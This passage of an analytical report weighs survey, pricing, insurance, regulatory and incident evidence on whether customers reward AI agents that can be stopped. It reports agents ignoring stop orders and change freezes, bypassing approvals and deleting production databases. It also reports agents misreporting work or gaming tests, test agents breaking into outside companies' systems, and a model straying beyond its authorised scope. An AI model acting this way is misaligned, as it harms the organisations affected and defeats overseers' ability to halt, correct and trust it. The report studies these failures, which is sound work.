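But there is also evidence that firms have given agents a great deal to do without first making sure they could stop them quickly. In the Illumio survey, besides the 70 per cent who let AI do things that used to need approval, 62 per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment, as in the retailer's overnight job, with nobody checking its work.

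ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* adds that 86 per cent of the firms in Salt's survey use at least one agent and 60 per cent run more than ten, yet only 17.5 per cent can automatically stop one that starts to behave unexpectedly. Most of the rest can still stop an agent, though clumsily, by intervening by hand or taking the whole application down. They lack software that notices the problem and halts the agent without waiting for a person. EMA's question distinguishes automated from manual control a little better. Of its respondents, 32 per cent could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, while 55 per cent would need hours and manual steps. Another 8 per cent would find out only at a scheduled review, and 4 per cent only after measurable harm.

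So most firms can stop their agents eventually, but how much this helps depends on how fast the damage grows. If the retailer's engineer needed two hours to halt a job that deletes a thousand orders a minute, stopping it would save very few orders.

Firms themselves are more optimistic. In the Harness survey, 76 per cent believed they could disable or roll back a misbehaving agent in under 15 minutes, but only 33 per cent reported an instant kill switch. These figures don't establish Harness's conclusion that two-thirds of firms lack a mechanism fast enough to justify their confidence, because 39 per cent reported automated rollback, which might also be fast enough. If having one control were unrelated to having the other, about 59 per cent of firms would have at least one. Harness also warns in its notes on method that a capability which 33 per cent selected may exist in nearly all of the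 firms. Firms are probably still somewhat overconfident, but much less so than the gap between 76 and 33 per cent suggests. Rolling back an agent also only returns it to an earlier version, which wouldn't restore the retailer's deleted orders.

Other answers also suggest overconfidence. Of Illumio's respondents, 84 per cent said they could see how AI reaches their data and systems, but only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent takes. In Salt's survey, 64.5 per cent would need hours or days to work out everything a particular agent did yesterday. Firms can't choose to stop agents they don't know about, and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit body, found that 82 per cent of enterprises had such agents in their systems.

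This overconfidence is relevant to both claims. Firms may be deploying agents because they believe they can stop them. If so, stoppability does increase trust, but a mistaken belief in it increases trust just as much. And if three-quarters of firms already think they could disable an agent within 15 minutes, a developer will find it hard to charge them more for a better way to do it.

Firms with automatic stops may give their agents riskier work. Salt could check this by comparing the permissions granted by the 17.5 per cent of firms that have such stops with those granted by the rest, but its published summary doesn't include that comparison. Firms with slow controls may be keeping their agents on safe tasks. In the HFS survey, 60 per cent said that their most advanced agent either executes a single task or follows multi-step logic, such as processing an invoice and routing it for approval.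 A firm may reasonably not bother with a kill switch for work like that.

Harness compared firms with and without particular security controls and found that no single control went with noticeably fewer incidents. But firms often buy a control after a bad year, which would hide any benefit in a single survey. Also, a kill switch is meant to cut incidents short rather than prevent them, so its effect should appear in the size of the losses, and Harness reports only incident rates for this comparison.

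Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that firms put off tighter limits because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. He said firms plan to lock the agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". He has an interest in persuading them to do it sooner, but his account fits the coding records, in which users wrote broad permission rules to stop the prompts.

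### Faster approval and better control

In Avanade's survey, 87 per cent of respondents wanted faster authorisation, and 91 per cent of those also wanted more effective control, so about 79 per cent of all respondents wanted both. The overall share who wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI was also 87 per cent. This implies that respondents who wanted faster authorisation were more likely to want better control than those who did not, of whom only about 60 per cent wanted it.

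This pattern counts against dividing customers into a cautious group and an impatient one. It fits the idea that many customers want an agent that seldom pauses and stops when told. But part of the pattern may come from the questionnaire, since people who agree with one survey statement tend to agree with the next.

The wording also weakens the result. Respondents said that AI *initiatives* need faster authorisation, meaning a company's sign-off on a project, not the approval prompts an agent shows its user. "More effective" control could mean a stop key, better monitoring, or a committee that meets more often. If a respondent's main complaint was that approval takes six months, a faster procedure would give her both the faster authorisation and the more effective control she wanted. The survey covered chatbots, predictive analytics and older kinds of process automation as well as agents.

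Survey results on governance also depend on the question asked. In EMA's survey, 92 per cent were confident that their governance and compliance frameworks could keep pace with agents. When Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders, only 21 per cent said that their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 71 points. The questions also differ, and people can be confident in a framework without considering it mature.

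### The question nobody asked

None of these surveys asked firms whether they would give an agent more permissions, longer runs or riskier work if they could stop it more reliably. HFS listed ten possible barriers to scaling agents, from unready data to workforce anxiety, but the lack of a way to stop them wasn't among them, so respondents couldn't rank it.

Strike48 asked 100 heads of security about using AI agents for first-level work in a security operations centre, which mostly means sorting through alerts. Fifty-two per cent said they didn't trust the outputs enough to let agents act by themselves. Asked about specific worries, 71 per cent feared that an agent might do something unintended or harmful, and 69 per cent feared wrong answers. When Strike48 asked what would make them seriously evaluate such a product within 90 days, the most common answer was proven results, such as demonstrations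 and trials on their own data.

This supports the view that customers mainly want evidence of competence. But the sample is small, and buyers decide whether to evaluate a product well before they decide what to let it do. A buyer might want proof that the agent works before taking a meeting, and insist on a stop control before signing. Strike48 argues that security teams need adjustable human control to trust agents, but its summary doesn't give the number of respondents who asked for it.

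Salt's chief executive, Roey Eliyahu, told ITPro that being able to trace agents and stop them automatically "is what lets enterprises give AI agents the autonomy they need", but Salt's survey did not test this claim.

A survey could test whether being easy to stop affects which jobs managers would give an agent. Every manager would read the same description of the agent, except that a random half would be told it halts within seconds and the rest that halting it takes an hour. They would then choose which jobs from a list they would assign to it. Their answers would still be intentions, which they might not act on. Altman, for example, resolved to limit Codex but gave up after two hours.

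### What individuals would delegate

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed their 289 adults between April and July 2026. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person judged one from each area, which gave 2,601 judgments. For each task, participants said how much they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from "none" to "the entire amount". They were more willing to hand over travel and communication than mental health, physical health and professional work.

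People wanted the agent to do more of a task if they trusted it more to complete the task, expected to save money, had already used AI for the task, or wanted AI to take the lead in a joint effort. They wanted it to do less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for the other factors, although it was the reason that the executives surveyed by HFS gave most often. "Trust" here mostly means believing that the agent would do the job, so one would expect it to be linked with delegation if customers care about competence. But the same person gave both answers within a few minutes, and someone who likes the idea of an agent may rate it highly on everything.

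The study's conclusion is that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work while a person stays involved or has the last word. This conclusion comes from a different question, in which people who wanted at least a little automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. A researcher sorted the answers into groups, and one answer could fall into several. In 66.2 per cent of answers, people asked the AI to help, advise or work alongside them, and in 48.0 per cent they asked it to carry out the task itself. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept the right to review, approve, override or make the final decision.

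On that count, few people ask for control unprompted, but 8.8 per cent is probably a minimum because they weren't asked about it. When EY surveyed senior leaders in the United States, 89 per cent agreed that built-in human intervention will always be crucial. The two groups differ in many ways, but much of the gap must come from whether the survey asked about the idea directly.

People may also not realize that they want to be able to stop an agent or preview its actions until they have watched one act. Communication was one of the areas that Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were most willing to hand over, but nearly all the students who watched OpenClaw send an email said they had wanted a preview. This is a reason to give less weight to what people say about agents they have only read about.

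Each respondent also stated what they would pay, once or monthly, for an automated version of every task. Wheeler and colleagues gave everyone the same general definition of an agent and did not vary whether, or how easily, a person could stop it. So their figures can show what people think automating a task is worth, but not whether they would pay extra for an agent that stops when told.

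## What firms buy, insure and are required to have

Nobody in those surveys had to pay for an agent that stops when told. Companies that sell control software have had to decide whether to charge for a stop control, and insurers have had to decide whether customers who have one should pay less for cover. Some firms buy a stop control because the law requires it, so those purchases aren't evidence that they want one.

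### Charging for the switch, or for knowing when to use it

The most informative price list is for Agent 365, which Microsoft put on general sale on 1 May 2026. VentureBeat's *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents* describes it as a central system that a firm's IT and security staff use to observe, govern and secure its agents. It costs $15 per user per month and is also included in Microsoft 365 E7, a $99 bundle with the Copilot assistant and Microsoft's security software.

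According to a Microsoft licensing FAQ (2026), any customer with a Microsoft cloud subscription can see a list of its agents and block or delete them at no extra cost. The $15 licence adds threat detection, automatic blocking, controls on the tools an agent may use, and more detailed analytics.

That division fits the earlier calculation, in which a working key was worth little to the retailer unless its engineer noticed failures in time. Microsoft's launch announcement (2026) similarly argues that a helpful workflow can turn into leaked data or misused tools "in seconds". An administrator who has to find the right page and click "block" would be too late. Microsoft profits if customers believe this, but it is probably true of some failures.

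The $15 also covers features that have little to do with stopping an agent, such as keeping compliance records and preventing data leaks. It is therefore impossible to tell from the price how much customers would pay for the ability to halt an agent alone, and the E7 bundle makes this even harder to estimate. The FAQ lists "block" as a function but doesn't specify how quickly it halts a task already under way.

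The price doesn't depend on what the agent could damage. One licensed user can be responsible for any number of agents, so the retailer would pay $180 a year for the engineer who owns the overnight agent, whether it schedules meetings or restructures the order database. If Microsoft thought customers valued control in proportion to the stakes, it might try to charge more for riskier work, though it says it chose per-user pricing because customers find it familiar and predictable. (The $15 is also an add-on. Large firms must already have Microsoft 365 E5, a costlier office and security package, or two separate security suites.)

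Running an agent can cost more than controlling it. Microsoft charges $0.40 an hour for a virtual computer that an agent can work on. Using one for eight hours a night costs $96 over 30 days, more than six times the price of the control licence.

Customers also have cheap substitutes for a kill switch. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent its own identity and revoking its access through existing cloud controls. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, suggests credentials that expire after a set time, so an agent can't run indefinitely. A password that expired at 6 a.m. would limit the damage if the retailer's job overran, even if nobody was watching.

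Other companies sell products for problems that a basic switch doesn't solve. Nvidia launched Sentry in September 2026 to monitor agents and quarantine any that leave their boundaries. Rubrik announced Agent Rewind in 2025 to trace an agent's changes and undo them from backups. These products suggest that sellers see a market for detection, containment and recovery, although a launch doesn't show how many customers pay.

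### What insurers ask about

Insurers have a direct financial reason to charge less for agents that can be stopped. In the retailer's example, failures cost an average of 150 a night without a stop control and 34 with one, so an insurer covering those losses could lower its charge by 116 and be no worse off. But if the engineer would notice only one failure in ten, the average loss is still 135.5, and the insurer can afford a discount of only 14.5. An insurer that tested the stop control, but not whether anyone would use it, would charge far too little.

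Some insurers have chosen not to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for some professional and directors' liability policies. It applies to claims arising from almost any use of AI. Neither wording makes an exception for customers who can stop the system. Under such a clause, the retailer would bear the loss from a runaway agent however good its stop control was, so it would have more reason to have one but would get no insurance discount for it.

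The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, raised $15 million to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, is the obvious place to look for a stop control that is tested and benefits the company that builds it.

The January 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 49 controls, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, and none is specifically about shutdown. The closest requires a way for people to intervene promptly when the AI's outputs are harmful or wrong. A stop key would probably meet this requirement, but so might a button that transfers a chat to a human. Other controls restrict the agent's access and actions, or require logs and a plan for failures with a named person in charge. These protections are useful, but an agent could have all of them and still keep running after being told to stop.

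CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that not every AIUC-1 control applies to every agent. A certificate lasts twelve months, with technical tests at least every three months. In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, an accredited AIUC-1 auditor, gives a partial list of what the tests cover: hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. He doesn't mention a test of how long an agent takes to stop when ordered to.

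Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, raises a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company selling the agents decides which of them to certify and chooses the auditor. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The strength of that reply depends on how much of those losses AIUC bears itself and how much it passes to other insurers.

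There is little sign that any insurer charges less for a tested stop control. A writer at Insurance Thought Leadership has seen no public demonstration that test results affect premiums. The writer quotes Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, which judged in June 2026 that current AI evaluations aren't fit for underwriting. Most underwriters instead ask how the customer approves and oversees its AI. AIUC may be an exception, since its standards lead discussed how AIUC-1 drives insurance rates in Deploy Securely's *Insuring AI in an agentic future*. Even so, a discount for the whole AIUC-1 certificate would mostly reward things other than the ability to stop an agent.

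The technology commentator Mark Lynd reports that some insurers now ask whether a customer can stop a misbehaving agent within 60 seconds without the supplier's help, and treat the answer as pass or fail. One commentator's report is weak evidence of what insurers do. If he is right, though, a stop control helps a firm qualify for insurance, but stopping an agent in one second gives the firm no advantage over stopping it in 59. Developers would then have a reason to supply a control that meets the limit, but little reason to improve it further.

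### Does safety explain Anthropic's revenue?

People who argue that safety wins business customers usually cite Anthropic's growth. Fortune reported in December 2025 that the company was on course for annualised revenue of nearly $10 billion, over ten times what it made in 2024. Figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors in summer 2025 showed Anthropic ahead in API revenue, by $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion. A survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of the enterprise market at about a third and OpenAI's at a quarter. OpenAI disputes the survey.

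The best evidence that safety contributed comes from Salesforce. Nick Johnston, who runs its technology partnerships, told Fortune that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed for a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. Finance and health care firms have a lot to lose from a failure, so one would expect them to pay the most for protection.

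But the safety they valued was resistance to misuse, not the ability to stop an agent. Fortune reports, for example, that users find it hard to make Claude reveal company secrets, produce hate speech or explain how to build a bioweapon. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. She was mainly describing competence, though an agent that follows instructions well might also be more likely to obey a stop order.

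Claude's coding ability is the most important alternative explanation. Claude led nearly all public coding benchmarks until shortly before the Fortune article appeared. Fortune itself concludes that Claude wins business customers largely because it does better at tasks they care about. The design company Figma chose Claude for a product that builds working apps from written instructions because Claude's code was consistently impressive. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some office software because Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better.

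The timing also suggests that coding drove Anthropic's revenue growth. The company had emphasised safety for years before its revenue multiplied in 2025, so that emphasis alone can't explain the increase. Claude Code came out in February of that year. Safety might still have been necessary if cautious firms would have refused an equally capable model from a company they didn't trust.

Anthropic also had help from Amazon, which committed $8 billion to it and built Claude into its cloud service, the largest in the world. This made Claude easy for existing Amazon customers to buy. Anthropic concentrated on businesses while OpenAI put much of its effort into consumers, so one would expect Anthropic to do relatively well in API sales even if no customer cared about safety.

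Claude cost considerably more than its rivals, which Fortune attributes to firms' willingness to pay for slightly more accurate work on essential tasks. In November 2025, new models from OpenAI and Google beat Claude on some coding benchmarks. If Claude had stayed behind for a year and customers had kept paying the higher price, that would have been good evidence that they wanted more than accuracy. But Anthropic released a better model within weeks and regained most of its lead, so Fortune's explanation wasn't tested.

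Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September. Anthropic therefore seems to have overtaken OpenAI in total revenue by the summer, and OpenAI may have caught up since. This order could be wrong, because the figures come from different dates and may define annualised revenue differently.

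OpenAI's apparent jump came after it disclosed in July that its agents had escaped their restrictions and broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. If the figures are roughly right, enough customers kept buying to outweigh any who left. The figures don't show how fast OpenAI would have grown without the incident.

Stop controls can't explain much of the revenue gap between the companies, because both sell coding agents that users can stop. Revenue would be more useful evidence if one company's agents stopped measurably more reliably and its sales rose fastest among customers who could tell the difference.

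### Stop controls that the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the most explicit duty to make AI systems stoppable. A company that supplies a high-risk AI system must design it so that the people overseeing it can monitor it for anomalies and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The system must then halt "in a safe state". This requires more than a way to kill the process, since that could leave a database unsafely half-restructured.

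The retailer's agent would almost certainly fall outside the rule. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI in certain regulated products. Most coding and database work falls into neither group. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, as the National Law Review reported, a new law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Judging by the kinds of system involved, the earlier date applies to the uses and the later date to the products. Nobody can yet measure the effect of Article 14 on sales. Some suppliers may have built stop controls to meet the original deadline, so a new stop button in a 2026 product isn't necessarily a response to customers.

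In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill, which isn't law, would apply to companies that sell access to AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if the companies made at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off particular users and shut the system down entirely.

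Under the bill, the developer would control the shutdown switch, and the government could order the developer to use it in an emergency. The retailer's engineer wouldn't get a better way to stop an agent, but the bill's reporting requirement is more relevant to her. A developer would have 15 days to tell the government about any case, outside testing, in which somebody or something interfered with a lawful shutdown order, or in which a system hid its actions from a shutdown mechanism. Customers would need this kind of information to judge whose agents stop reliably. However, the bill exempts non-public information in these reports from freedom-of-information laws, so it might do little to help buyers verify what they are getting.

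The maximum fine is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. The lower fine would weigh least on the companies with the most powerful systems. Over a year it comes to $730 million, which is more than the whole covered revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold, but only about 1 per cent of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue.

IT Brew reports that a Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". California Governor Gavin Newsom's 2026 executive order goes less far, since it asks experts for recommendations and doesn't require any developer to install a switch. Gulf News reports that the recommendations are to cover, among other things, emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work.

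The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published interim guidance that is more relevant to ordinary firms. It came out on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, and formal guidance will replace it. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC tells organisations they should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. This may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the underlying model, as well as ending its process.

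The NCSC also suggests trying agents during office hours, when more people are watching, and letting them work overnight or at weekends only once the controls have proved effective. This closely matches the case for stoppability, which is that firms will let agents run unattended for longer if they can control them better. But it is a recommendation, and the surveys suggest that many firms have done things in the opposite order.

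Other official advice would make a stop control less important. Guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with other agencies recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. A retailer that followed it would keep its engineer on the database job even if the agent could always be stopped. Earlier British advice, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, is more compatible with giving an agent such a job. Under that advice, teams should decide before deployment who monitors the agent and who may stop it.

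### What a duty does to the price

When the law requires a stop control, developers can't sell an agent without one. In the invented example, an agent with a stop control is worth 51 a night to the retailer, who wouldn't use an agent without one. If only one developer sold agents with stop controls, it could charge nearly 51. Once the law requires every developer to include one, they undercut each other until the price falls towards the cost of supplying the agent, and the retailer keeps most of the 51.

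Developers as a group may still gain, because agents do work that the retailer would otherwise have given its staff. But no single developer earns a premium for meeting a standard that its rivals must meet too. A developer could charge more for exceeding the standard, for instance with an agent that stops more reliably, if customers could see the difference.

The duty also protects careful developers, who would otherwise pay extra to make their agents stoppable and earn no more than careless ones. Under a rule, both pay, so the alignment tax no longer puts careful developers at a disadvantage. This is a good argument for regulation, but it assumes that the market fails to reward stoppability. A developer that expected stoppability to pay for itself would need the rule less. The House bill would leave some of this problem, because developers below its revenue threshold could keep selling without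 the extra cost.

### What happened in algorithmic trading

Financial firms had a similar experience when they let software trade shares by itself. On 1 August 2012, a fault made software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, flood the market with unwanted orders. In about 45 minutes, the software made over four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

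Knight owned the software, and nothing in it prevented a shutdown. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm failed to install new code on one of its eight servers, which then ran an old function that should no longer have been in use. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once the losses began, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made things worse. A program that responded more reliably to stop commands wouldn't have helped, because Knight needed to notice the fault sooner and know what to switch off.

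The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule that already required trading firms to have risk controls, so the requirement hadn't prevented the loss. The EU later adopted more detailed requirements, which have applied since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It must also know which algorithm and which trader each order came from. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds, and a strategy that repeats itself too many times must switch off until a designated person restarts it.

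These rules define the control by its effect on orders, so they suit agents better than a duty merely to halt a program. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. A requirement modelled on the trading rules would also cover pending payments, though it couldn't recall completed ones, just as the kill function can't undo a completed trade.

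How quickly an agent can be stopped also matters. Gulf News reports that OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the relevant activity unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. That may be fast enough for many agents, but a firm losing money at Knight's rate would lose about $300 million in half an hour.

The timing suggests that the EU's kill function requirement did not play a large role in firms' adoption of trading algorithms. When the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) examined a sample of EU shares in 2013, years before the requirement applied, high-frequency trading already made up between 24 and 43 per cent of the value traded, depending on the definition. Some firms already had their own ways to stop their software, so this doesn't show that they would have trusted software they couldn't stop. ESMA's 2021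 review reported no fundamental problems with the rules, which is some evidence that mandatory stop controls are compatible with a large market for automated trading.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of the kill function. The duty applied to every EU trading firm at once, alongside many other requirements, so there was no obvious comparison group. Trading firms also often write their own algorithms and bear the losses themselves, so they can profit from a better stop control without persuading a customer that it works. A company selling agents has to earn its return by charging more or selling more.

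## What case reports show

Knight Capital's failure showed how its controls performed in practice, which no survey could have done. Failures of AI agents are now on public record too, and for each one we can ask who could halt the agent, whether the halt worked, and what customers or sellers did afterwards. If stoppability earns trust, customers should react more strongly to an agent that keeps going after a stop order than to one that makes an ordinary mistake.

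### Agents that users had to stop from outside

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures into 12 kinds, with some incidents belonging to several. The incidents date from 2016 to 2026, and the paper uses "agent" broadly enough to include chatbots, smart speakers and a Tesla on Autopilot. In 453 incidents, a person took part in each action. In the other 242, the system took the lead, which makes them much more like the retailer's overnight job.

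In 17 of those 242, somebody tried to stop or override the system and failed to regain control. In 54, people could see the problem but had no real chance to act before the damage, and in 38 nobody noticed an error until it had affected later steps or other people. Lack of time was therefore reported about three times as often as a failed stop. The researchers warn that their counts reflect what gets reported, not how often each failure happens, but this is the pattern one would expect if late detection and too little time to act limit the value of a stop control more than disobedience does.

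| Case | Who might have halted it | What happened | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw agent in a Gmail inbox | The user, an alignment director at Meta | It ignored repeated stop commands until she ended the process on her computer | Over 200 emails |
| Cursor agent at PocketOS | Anyone watching | It finished in about nine seconds | A production database and its backups |
| Replit's coding agent | A company founder, who had ordered a freeze on changes | It ignored the freeze | A production database |
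| Amazon's Kiro agent | A second person, who had to approve production changes | It had inherited an engineer's access and bypassed the approval | A cloud service in mainland China, down for about 13 hours |
| Dispatch bot at an Australian telecoms firm | Staff | It kept sending out technicians while they tried to stop it | Needless visits, at substantial cost |

The OpenClaw case is the clearest example of a failed stop. The user couldn't halt the agent from her phone, apparently because her commands reached it as messages that it had to act on. Ending the process on her computer worked at once because it didn't require the agent to follow a command, but the emails were gone by the time she got there. An engineer at home at 3 a.m. could easily be in the same position.

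Wang and colleagues write that users who regained control "generally did so from outside the interaction". They cite three cases but don't say how many users did so overall. Two are the OpenClaw user and the telecoms firm, where an administrator had to step in. The third is a German man whose smart speaker was blasting music at 2 a.m. He couldn't reach the speaker from his phone, so police entered his flat and unplugged it.

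That is mainly a criticism of where makers put the controls, more than of the agents themselves. A prohibition typed into a prompt is only one of the instructions that affect what the model does, so a stop control should probably work from outside the conversation, as long as the user can reach it quickly. The retailer would do better to give its engineer a button on her phone that revokes the agent's database login than a chat window where she can type "stop".

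The researchers didn't record whether the people in these incidents kept using the agent, so the study gives little evidence about lost customers. Amazon tightened its review requirements after the Kiro outage, which was at least the second such disruption within months. The researchers describe only one case in which customers reportedly cancelled, and it didn't involve a stop order. Cursor's support agent, answering as "Sam", invented a policy limiting users to one device, and some of them reported cancelling their subscriptions. Customers evidently do cancel over ordinary mistakes, at least when the mistake appears to be company policy.

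### The complaint about babysitting

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) looked at more everyday failures. The researchers collected 163,487 posts made between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, many of them about coding tools. They used a language model to find 4,367 posts about an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user didn't expect. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories in seven groups.

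| Group | Share of failures | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Runs on long after it has stopped making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction or departs from an agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports work it didn't do |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Works outside the task, or takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | States a wrong answer with confidence |
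| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Shows one customer's data to another |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes a test without solving the problem |

The title comes from a user who found that having to "babysit" most of an agent's actions took several times longer than doing the work alone. This is a single post, which the researchers paraphrase, and they didn't measure how many users feel the same. In terms of the earlier calculation, the burden of monitoring exceeded the value of the finished work. A better stop key wouldn't have helped much, since the problem was how often the agent needed watching.

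None of the 23 categories is specifically about an agent that carries on after a stop order. In the largest category, at 15.4 per cent, the agent keeps running and uses up time or paid computing without getting anywhere, and the user wishes it would stop by itself. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A stop key saves money in such cases only if somebody is there to press it. For the retailer, a limit on the agent's running time or spending would save money even while its engineer slept.

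Users complained more often about an agent that took a serious step without asking (4.2 per cent of failures) than about one that asked unnecessarily (1.2 per cent). This is weak evidence that people mind pauses less than critics of stoppability usually assume, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an annoying question. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, they found essentially no correlation between how often a failure came up on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it.

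The survey itself is better evidence. Each participant read descriptions of five kinds of failure and rated them from 1 to 5. Unnecessary asking scored about 1.9 for severity, and bypassing a security control about 4.2. Participants were also reluctant to delegate again after a bypass, rating their willingness at 2.1. If they feel the same about an agent that bypasses a stop control, that supports the claim that customers would reject agents that resist being halted. However, only 17 people rated security bypasses, and only 5 of those had experienced one.

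Participants who had experienced a failure were about 0.9 points more willing to delegate again than those who only thought one plausible. Real failures may tend to be milder than imagined ones. Mittal and colleagues also recruited people who already used agents heavily, so their sample may have missed people who stopped using agents after a failure.

The users who stayed mostly changed how they worked. Among those who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36 per cent of the remedies they described. Others cut the agent's permissions or checked its work by hand. One participant threw away everything an agent had done outside its task and redid the work, but rated the failure only slightly serious and expected to delegate again. This is consistent with users mostly wanting the job done, though code is unusually easy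 to throw away.

Participants also expected the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice.

### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had the legal right and presumably the technical means to stop its agents, while Hugging Face could only defend itself against them. But according to psychologist Mike Brooks's commentary on the incident, *Who Controls AI When We Can't Control Ourselves?*, OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own models until after Hugging Face had gone public, more than a week later. For days, OpenAI's ability to stop the agents didn't help Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't know there was anything to stop. OpenAI has since deactivated the system responsible.

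Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Two of the three organisations learned of it only when Anthropic told them. Brooks adds that one of the models realised its target was real and stopped on its own. Training agents never to pause on their own would spare users some annoyance, but it would also remove some protection.

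If customers value control, the incident should have made them more cautious, even though it happened in a test and not in a customer's business. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that it had done so two months later. It describes companies limiting what agents can do and which systems they can reach, and specifying when a person must step in.

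Their evidence that this was a reaction to the Hugging Face incident is weak. The figures they cite come from the HFS and Infosys survey, which was published earlier in the year and so probably before the incident. The survey can show that firms were cautious, but not that the incident made them cautious. Most of the people they interviewed work for companies that sell AI or security services, and none of them names a firm that withdrew a permission or delayed a purchase.

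Two of the interviewees recommend limiting what an agent can do. Sharda Tickoo of TrendAI, a security company, thinks a kill switch should be the last line of defence. She thinks firms should first limit how much damage a wrong decision can do, for example by giving several specialised agents narrow jobs instead of giving one agent access to everything. Amit Verma of Neuron7.ai would let an agent take some actions directly, require confirmation for others and block the rest. On this view, a stop control is necessary, but firms would hand over more work mainly because the agent's permissions are limited.

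Arun Ramchandran, who runs the software company QBurst, goes further and advises most firms to use cheaper, less capable models for now. If many took that advice, the makers of the most advanced agents would lose revenue. But he cites cost as well as security, and OpenAI's reported revenue kept growing after the incident. The evidence is consistent with some firms tightening their limits and most continuing to buy, but it's too weak to show how many did either.

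### A model that OpenAI didn't release

In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI thereby gave up some sales, at least for a while.

This initially looks like the best example yet of a negative alignment tax. A developer had a new product nearly ready to sell, but it stayed off the market because it lacked a safety property. A more controllable version of the same model could have started earning revenue in October.

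How much OpenAI lost is unknown, but it was probably less than it seems, because the company could still sell GPT-6 Astra and lost only the extra revenue the newer model would have brought in. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI takes in $4 billion a month and the new model would have raised that by 3 per cent. Each month of delay would then cost $120 million. That would be a large budget for better training, but it is a small share of the company's revenue. The loss could have been several times larger if customers had left for a rival with a newer model.

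Customers also may not have had much to do with the decision. None had refused to buy GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have expected them to, or it may have feared lawsuits, regulators or another incident like the one in July. If it acted to avoid harming outsiders, the decision is evidence of responsibility or legal risk, but little evidence of what buyers will pay for.

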